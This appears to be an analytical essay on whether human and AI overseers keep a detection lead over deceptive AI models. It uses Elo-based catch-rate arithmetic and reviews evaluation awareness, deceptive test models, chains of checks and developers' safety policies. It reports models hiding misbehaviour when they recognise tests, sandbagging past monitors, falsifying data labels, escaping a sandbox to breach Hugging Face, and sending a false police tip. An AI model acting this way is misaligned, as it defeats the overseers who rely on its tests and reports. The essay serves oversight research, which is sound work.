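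Forecasting other AI abilities has been similarly difficult. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two newer models then outperformed that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the danger level were ten times the current task length, models would reach it in about 27 months at the first rate and about 16 months at the second. The newest models also completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test had little room left to measure further improvement. UK AISI concluded that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

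### A model that recognises the test

These forecasts concern abilities that models appear to show in full, but a model that recognises a test of its honesty may hold back. Models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they may be being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found more evaluation awareness in newer and higher-tier models on every test it reported, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*. This is consistent with awareness growing with capability, though a model's tier reflects more than its size.

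If models hold back when they recognise a test, the trend in test results can be the reverse of the real one. In the example below, each model misbehaves twice as often in real use as the one before it, but never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Only the 96% in this example resembles a measured figure.

| Model | Misbehaviour in real use | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour that testers see |
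|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Second | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Third | 8% | 96% | 0.3% |

Results from Apollo Research show how hard it can be to rule this out. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. But at one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51%. Apollo had only three days for testing and did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

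UK AISI has urged similar caution about its own sabotage tests. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage, Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, but the institute says models' growing awareness of being evaluated is one reason to be careful with such results.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may not act differently if it does. It also matters how often the model suspects a test in real use. The danger comes from a deceptive model that can tell tests from real use, because one that suspected a test everywhere would have to behave well everywhere, at least until something convinced it that an opportunity was real.

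OpenAI tried to make its simulations of internal coding tasks hard to distinguish from the real tasks. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redid the last step of real tasks, and Sol then tried to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown evaluation awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

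This is fairly good evidence that suspicion Astra wrote down does not explain its better record. It is weaker evidence against unwritten suspicion, which is a real possibility for a model that can do many minutes' worth of reasoning without text. As models improve at unwritten reasoning, developers will find it harder to measure evaluation awareness too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model showed even more signs of evaluation awareness.

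Testers can partly avoid the problem by telling a model to deceive, as most tests of monitors do. The model then has no reason to hide its willingness, but it could still fail on purpose. Suppose a model is exactly at the crossing, so it would evade its overseer half the time if it tried. If it deliberately fails half of the attempts that would have worked, testers will measure a catch rate of 75%, which looks like a lead of about 190 Elo points for the overseer. OpenAI has found that Astra, when told to, can strategically underperform without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. Weaker models are less able to do so, so the measurement is likely to be least accurate near the crossing.

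Developers might fall back on a new model's similarity to earlier ones, as Anthropic's risk report partly did for Claude Opus 4.6. That is reasonable when little has changed, but control over reasoning text rose from 1.7% to 60.9% within two releases. OpenAI says the reasons for trusting one generation may not be enough to trust the next, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

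### Building deceptive test models

Before relying on each new model, developers can train a copy of it to have a hidden aim and test whether the overseer finds that aim. Because they know the aim, they can measure the overseer's catch rate at that level of capability without extrapolating.

UK AISI's auditing game was a test of this kind. It compared ten detection methods, and investigators had to identify models that concealed their abilities. The investigators did poorly, but Jordan Taylor, who led the work, is more positive about test models in general. In an informal introduction to *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor writes that overseers can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, but that this is much harder if the model is unaware, as with a fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Taylor also warns that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode today".

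A convincing result would take a lot of test models. If an overseer caught five deceptive models out of five, that would show with 95% confidence only that its true catch rate was above about 55%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was above 95% would require it to catch 59 out of 59. The 59 would also have to differ in how their deception can be detected, because models trained by the same method may all share the same telltale sign.

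The bigger doubt is whether models made deceptive for a test resemble models that become deceptive on their own. Developers give a test model its aim quickly and for a known purpose, while a deceptively aligned model would acquire its aim, and the habit of hiding it, during ordinary training. The test model may therefore be easier to catch. If so, the catch rate in tests is an upper limit on the rate for deceptively aligned models, and the crossing will come earlier than the tests suggest. As with role-play, failing to catch a test model is more informative than catching one.

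### Auditing older models later

Developers can also use a better overseer to re-examine an old model and count the faults the original overseer missed. If the original overseer found 20 faults and the later audit finds those 20 and five more, the original caught 80% at most, since the later audit may also have missed some.

Repeating this over several generations would produce the series of catch rates that developers need. Suppose later audits show that the original overseers caught 95%, 88% and 76% of faults in three successive generations. In log-odds, the catch rate fell by 0.95 and then by 0.84. At that average pace, it would reach 50% about 1.3 generations after the last model. These rates would predict the crossing much better than scores for control over reasoning text, because they measure the overseer's actual performance.

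Thorough audits produce results late. If they run two generations behind, the newest model could already be past the crossing by the time developers see the trend. The audits would also miss any deception that fools the later overseer too, and in a chain of checks, a later overseer might itself be deceptive.

OpenAI has tried something similar with its monitoring system, replaying the records of the July attack on Hugging Face with new safeguards in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built these safeguards after the attack, so it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

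An incident in September was a fairer test because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. However, the model's action was visible in the records, so the quick response is weak evidence of how well the system would detect skilled concealment.

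OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text of several earlier models during training, which could have taught them to write reasoning that looks good. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A trend line needs to start from models whose reasoning was honest, so there is some doubt about using these models as a baseline.

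People outside the company may be better placed to ask such questions. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims, including that overseers could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert them. Apollo will have access to unreleased models, training checkpoints and training data. With the checkpoints, the team could look for when in training a change began, which is difficult with finished models alone.

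### Expert judgement

Where measurements are unavailable, researchers can ask people who know the systems well. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues used interviews with experts to rate how likely each form of deterioration was and how badly it would damage oversight. They rated a problem "likely" if they gave it a 55–75% chance of reaching a stated severity before AI research and development was fully automated. The ratings do not cover systems that are far more capable than people.

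This method is better at predicting whether oversight will get worse than when. If twenty of the ways *Loss of Oversight* lists for oversight to get worse each had an independent 10% chance of happening, there would be an 88% chance of at least one. Experts can therefore be quite sure that oversight will deteriorate without being sure how. The "before full automation" deadline has no fixed date either, and automation could itself speed up the deterioration.

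UK AISI's later tests provide an early check on these judgements. Within seven months, many of the properties it tracked had weakened, as the experts' views implied, but some weakened faster than the institute expected. Researchers who studied unwritten reasoning also saw faster progress than they had expected. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, but developers who use such forecasts should probably allow for the crossing coming earlier than predicted. UK AISI still says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

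The experts also disagreed about questions that affect the measurements themselves, including whether evidence from *honeypots* (staged opportunities to misbehave) means much and whether developers will switch to *latent reasoning*, in which a model thinks in internal numbers and writes little or none of its reasoning as text. Such a switch would end the series of scores for control over reasoning text, however regular its growth had been. Overseers would have to judge the new models mainly by their actions and activations, for which they have no comparable series of scores.

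## How wide the margin should be

Developers who cannot tell where the crossing is have to stop some distance before it. They would have to stop early even if they could predict it exactly, because half of all deceptive models pass the overseer's checks at that point. The practical limit is the highest capability at which the overseer still catches as many deceptive models as the developers need, and that can be far below the crossing.

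### The lead that a catch rate requires

Rearranging the Elo formula gives the lead an overseer needs for any catch rate *p*:

required lead = 400 × log10(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Catch rate | Required lead | Highest safe capability in the two-line model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1840 |
| 90% | 382 | 1077 |
| 95% | 512 | 817 |
| 99% | 798 | 243 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | None |

The last column assumes steps of 100 points and an overseer's lead of 920 − 0.5g. A developer who wanted a 95% catch rate would have to stop about 1,000 points of capability before the crossing, and one who wanted 99.9% could not start, because even the initial lead of 920 points would be too small.

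The distance between the safe limit and the crossing is the required lead divided by the difference between the two slopes. If deception skill rose by 0.9 per point of capability instead of 1.3, the crossing would move from 1840 to 9200, but the limit for a 95% catch rate would be only 4085. To decide where to stop, developers therefore need to know both where the crossing lies and how quickly the lead is shrinking.

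A chain of checks needs a larger lead than a single check. For ten independent checks all to succeed with 95% probability, each must succeed about 99.5% of the time, which takes a lead of 916 points. A hundred checks would take a lead of 1,316 points, since every tenfold increase in the number of checks adds about 400 points.

These figures assume that every model in the chain is deceptive. If only one in ten is, a lead of about 507 points gives the ten-step chain the same 95% chance of letting no deceptive model through. Good evidence that deceptive aims are this rare would therefore reduce the required lead by about 400 points, but it would have to come from something other than the checks.

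### Dividing a large gap into steps

Engels and colleagues also worked out how many steps a chain should have. They start with a trusted overseer and a much more capable final model, and place the models in between at equal intervals of general capability. The chain succeeds only if every check does, so they multiply the catch rates. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every model is a deceiver.

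The theory is simplest if both skills rise by one point for each point of general capability. Let *A* be an overseer's lead over an equally capable deceiver, *D* the gap in capability between the first overseer and the final model, and *n* the number of steps. Each overseer is *D*/*n* points less capable than the model it checks, so:

lead at each step = *A* − *D*/*n*

chance that the chain succeeds = (catch rate at that lead)^*n*

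Suppose *A* is 600 and *D* is 1,000:

| Steps | Lead at each step | Catch rate at each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 6 | 433 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 550 | 96% | 44% |

The first few extra steps help a lot because each overseer faces a model much closer to its own level. But the lead can never exceed 600, however small the steps are, and each step adds another chance of failure. Beyond six steps, the added risk outweighs the benefit.

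When overseers have a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, or steps of about 174 points. Even with the best number of steps, *A* would have to be about 990 for a chain across this 1,000-point gap to have a 95% chance of success.

If the deceiver has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best, though it will usually fail. Suppose *A* is −200 and the final model is only 200 points above the first overseer. One check succeeds 9% of the time. With two smaller steps, each check succeeds 15% of the time, but both have to succeed, which happens only 2.3% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best when the two sides are exactly even at equal capability, and when the deceiver's advantage is extremely large. Their numerical results suggest that the same holds in between.

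### What the four games imply

Engels and colleagues then applied the theory to their four games, using the slopes they had measured. They considered a final model 400 points above the first overseer on the general capability scale. On Chatbot Arena, a gap that large means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds was:

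| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, so the Debate result shows little skill even though it looks much better than the others. The estimates generally get worse as the gap widens.

Detection improved faster than deception in both Mafia and Wargames, but the chains in those games would still nearly always fail. Besides improving faster, overseers need either a large lead at the start or enough time to build one.

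These estimates show that a chain of individually reasonable steps can be very unlikely to succeed overall, but they are not forecasts for real oversight. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general capability, so a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines well beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that neither skill levels off.

### Repeated risk

A small chance of failure adds up if developers keep taking it. If *f* is the chance that a step fails, the number of steps after which the chance of an unbroken chain falls to one half is:

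half-life = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *f*)

| Chance of failure at each step | Overseer's lead | Half-life in steps | Half-life at six models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 512 | 13.5 | 2.3 years |
| 1% | 798 | 69 | 11.5 years |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 693 | 115 years |

The formula assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step. In the two-line model it rises with each step, so a chain that continued past the 95% limit at 817 would have about a 41% chance of surviving its next six checks. The last of those six models would have a capability of 1417, still more than 400 points short of the crossing. A chain can therefore be more likely than not to fail even while every overseer is better at detection than the model it checks is at deception.

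Other industries set numerical limits on this kind of risk. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft fatalities and one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactor core damage. Suppose a developer checks six deceptive models a year and wants the chance of missing any of them to stay within the reactor limit. The overseer would need a lead of about 1,910 points in each check.

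The aircraft limit implies a much smaller lead because it applies to each hour of flight. An aircraft that flew non-stop for a year at that limit would have about an 8% chance of a fatal accident. For six checks a year to carry the same total risk, each would need a lead of about 730 points. Neither comparison is exact. A plane crash has limited consequences. A reactor's containment building may prevent core damage from becoming a disaster, just as other safeguards may contain a deceptive model that has passed its check.

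Engels and colleagues propose the name *Compton constant* for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000. For a single check to be that reliable, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,810 Elo points over the AI. Estimates of the constant range from negligible to more likely than not, so people who agree on an acceptable level of risk may still disagree about whether current plans meet it.

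Nobody could confirm leads this large by testing alone. An overseer would have to catch 299 out of 299 deceptive test models to show with 95% confidence that its catch rate was above 99%. To show that six checks a year met the reactor limit, it would have to catch about 180,000 without missing one.

### Overseers that share blind spots

Multiplying catch rates assumes that the checks fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

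Shared errors can make a whole chain more likely to succeed. Ten independent checks, each with a 95% catch rate, all succeed about 60% of the time. If the ten always succeed or fail together, that rises to 95%. But when such a chain fails, every check fails, so a later overseer is unlikely to discover the original mistake.

When several overseers check the same model, shared errors only make detection worse. Suppose three overseers each catch 80% of deceptive models. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will catch 99.2%. Now suppose each still catches 80% overall, but 5% of deceptive models hide in a way none of the three can recognise, and the overseers' errors are otherwise independent. Together they catch 94.6%, which lowers their combined lead from about 840 points to 500. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot cannot raise the catch rate above 95%.

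For this reason, a second overseer's independence can matter more than its skill. If one overseer catches 90% of deceptive models, adding a copy with identical errors would not improve detection, while adding an unrelated overseer that catches only 50% would raise the total to 95%, a gain of about 130 points. Developers could seek this independence by using another company's models or a different kind of evidence. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share some weaknesses.

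OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection intended to reduce reliance on any single one. Sandboxes and monitors fail for different reasons, so combining them should help more than adding another monitor of the same kind. But a model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at avoiding monitors, so developers cannot assume the two will fail independently.

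### Uncertainty about the lead

Developers would have to estimate the lead, and overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out. Suppose they estimate 512 points, but the true lead is equally likely to be 312 or 712. The catch rate is 86% at 312 points and 98% at 712, an average of 92%. The chance of missing a deceptive model is therefore 8% instead of the 5% they planned for. They would need an estimated lead of about 600 points to bring the average back to 95%.

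A more cautious developer might want to be 95% sure that the true lead is at least 512 points. If the estimate has a standard error of 100, that requires an estimated lead of about 676.

Large leads are also hard to measure, because they produce so few misses. If an overseer misses five of 500 deceptive test models, its estimated catch rate is 99%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 97.7% and 99.7%, which corresponds to a lead of about 650 to 1,000 points.

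This range covers only chance variation in the tests, as does the uncertainty that Engels and colleagues calculated for their ratings by repeatedly resampling their results. Neither covers the doubts about role-play and evaluation awareness. If the tests are misleading, running more tests of the same kind will only make developers more confident in a wrong answer.

### False alarms

An overseer can raise its catch rate by becoming more suspicious, and the Elo formula would count this as an increase in skill. The earlier example of an overseer with an AUROC of 95% shows the effect:

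| False alarms on honest models | Catch rate | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 85% | 301 |
| 25% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 99% | 798 |

The overseer's ability to tell honest models from deceptive ones is the same in every row. A required lead therefore means little unless developers also specify how many false alarms they will accept. To catch 99% of deceptive models with only 1% false alarms, the overseer would need an AUROC of about 99.95%.

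A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if developers can investigate each one with little effort, but much harder to accept when an alarm means rejecting a frontier model. If one model in ten is deceptive, an overseer that catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 25% of honest ones will reject 320 models out of 1,000, and 225 of those will be honest. Developers under commercial pressure could easily start to treat its warnings as mistakes.

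OpenAI's monitoring of training errs on the side of too many alarms. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends live monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches as large a share of misaligned actions as possible. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends all activity from its most advanced training runs directly to an AI reviewer rather than relying on probes to screen it first.

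Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The pause rule makes sense for a training run, which people can restart after an investigation. It would be harder to apply to a check of a model's aims, where an investigation may take weeks and still leave doubt.

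### The cost of stopping early

Stopping at the 95% limit in the two-line model means giving up more than half of the capability available before the crossing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the next model would contribute and how much harm it could do. Let *B* be the benefit of taking one more step, *H* the harm if a deceptive model passes, and *q* the chance that the next model is deceptive. The step is worth taking if:

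*B* > *q* × (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose *q* is 10%. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the catch rate has to be above 99%, which requires a lead of 798 points. The required lead rises to 1,200 points if the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit, and falls to 382 if it would be 100 times. Each tenfold disagreement about this ratio changes the required lead by about 400 points, so people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether to continue.

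Developers already accept some of these drawbacks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and says its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, which led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Competition makes stopping less attractive, because a rival with a smaller margin may build a similar model anyway. Anthropic changed its policy partly in response to this problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the February 2026 version, the company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Continuing is understandable if stopping would not reduce the overall danger, but a competitor's release does not widen the overseer's margin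 over Anthropic's own model. If every developer did the same, the company with the smallest margin would set the standard for all of them.

### What company policies specify

Company policies set limits in several ways, but rarely by how far the overseer is ahead of the AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development and nine include rules about how often to evaluate models.

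Google DeepMind has probably come closest to setting a threshold for deceptive ability. In February 2025, it introduced an approach to deceptive alignment that involves detecting when a model develops a baseline ability in *instrumental reasoning*, which is working out how to act now to achieve a later aim (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines the levels of concern as those at which a model could undermine human control if developers added no further safeguards. It calls these levels exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at them.

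A threshold like this could give a useful early warning, since a model may reach it well before it can deceive a strong overseer. But it measures only the model's skill, not the overseer's. If the overseer improved by 500 points, the threshold would stay the same, and if the overseer got worse, the model could overtake it before reaching the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before models reach its thresholds, which gives some margin, though it doesn't specify how much.

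Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1 in April 2026, adding "tracked" capability levels in some areas and merging misalignment with the risks from AI that does AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's original policy was closer to a required lead, because safeguards had to be ready before capability reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version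 3.4, in force since July, includes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with external review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its conclusions as likelihoods expressed in words. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely that they have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown. If they did, Anthropic judges that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

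Readers could assign quite different numbers to these words. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe from this source is 2%. If they mean 1% and 75%, it is 0.25%. The phrases avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell whether the margin grows or shrinks from one report to the next.

The report supports its view about unknown misalignment with several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and an assessment of the models themselves. An undetected flaw in Anthropic's assessments could affect its conclusions about both old and new models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than it would be if each kind were independent. Anthropic says the report could be wrong if models have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than it believes,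 or if they change suddenly with scale.

OpenAI is moving towards *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The company's 2025 framework set High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) listed deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards only as subjects for research. By August 2026 the company was rewriting those rules, according to *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026).

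Research at OpenAI that involves running AI agents now needs an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that checks each job's authorisation and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This limits how much a model can do after someone notices a problem, but does not make anyone more likely to notice it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. The company's guidelines do recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further training. A similar threshold for the catch rate on deceptive test models would come close to requiring that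 detection keep a lead over deception.

Anthropic wrote in an earlier discussion that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. An overseer's lead could help set that limit, together with estimates of how common deceptive models are and how much harm one could do. The Elo formula would then be one step in a longer argument, and at least one other step would probably be less certain.

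### Buffers in compute and time

Because skill is so hard to measure, developers may prefer to define the margin in quantities they can count directly. For example, they could test a model each time the computing power used to train it rises by a certain factor.

How much protection a margin gives depends on how quickly abilities change between tests. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 100 points of capability. In the two-line model, an overseer's catch rate would then fall from 95% to 91% after a fourfold increase in compute. That may be tolerable, but a sudden change could make the drop much larger. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, can emerge fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that an important change could also happen over a threefold increase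 or less, so widely spaced tests might miss it. Better training methods can also raise capability without extra compute.

The other option is to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announces that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In a chain of checks, this would give overseers two weeks to examine a model before it could influence its successor.

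The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. According to Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add 12 to 18 months.

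Past incidents give some idea of how long a useful wait might be. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the police, so a wait of 14 or 60 days would have been too short, but 90 days would have been enough. The unauthorised access in January 2026 went unnoticed until August, longer than any of these periods. A planned audit during the wait might find such problems sooner, but a model that was trying to hide could take longer to expose.

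Waiting between models widens the margin only if overseers improve during the wait. Otherwise, it only delays the same failure. In the two-line model, each 100-point step reduces the overseer's lead by 50 Elo points. If work on detection adds 25 points a month, developers need to wait two months between models to keep the lead constant. A 14-day wait would be enough only if detection improved by almost 110 points a month.

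Calendar time also becomes a poorer measure of capability as progress speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company tests its models every three months, they would then change roughly twice as much between tests.

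Waiting does have practical advantages. An outsider can verify a 60-day wait much more easily than an overseer's 512-point lead, and nobody has to agree on a theory of deception first. The clear drawback is lost time. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

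Developers could combine a time limit with a measured lead. Suppose an overseer leads by 612 points, needs a lead of at least 512 and loses 50 points with each step. The developers could take two more steps before the lead fell to the minimum, and would need a new measurement before the second. If it showed a faster decline, they would stop sooner, and if the overseer had improved, they could continue. Anthropic will similarly extend its current delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei also wants the law to block training or deployment at certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved correspondingly. To enforce such a rule, regulators would have to decide how much detection must improve for a given gain in capability.
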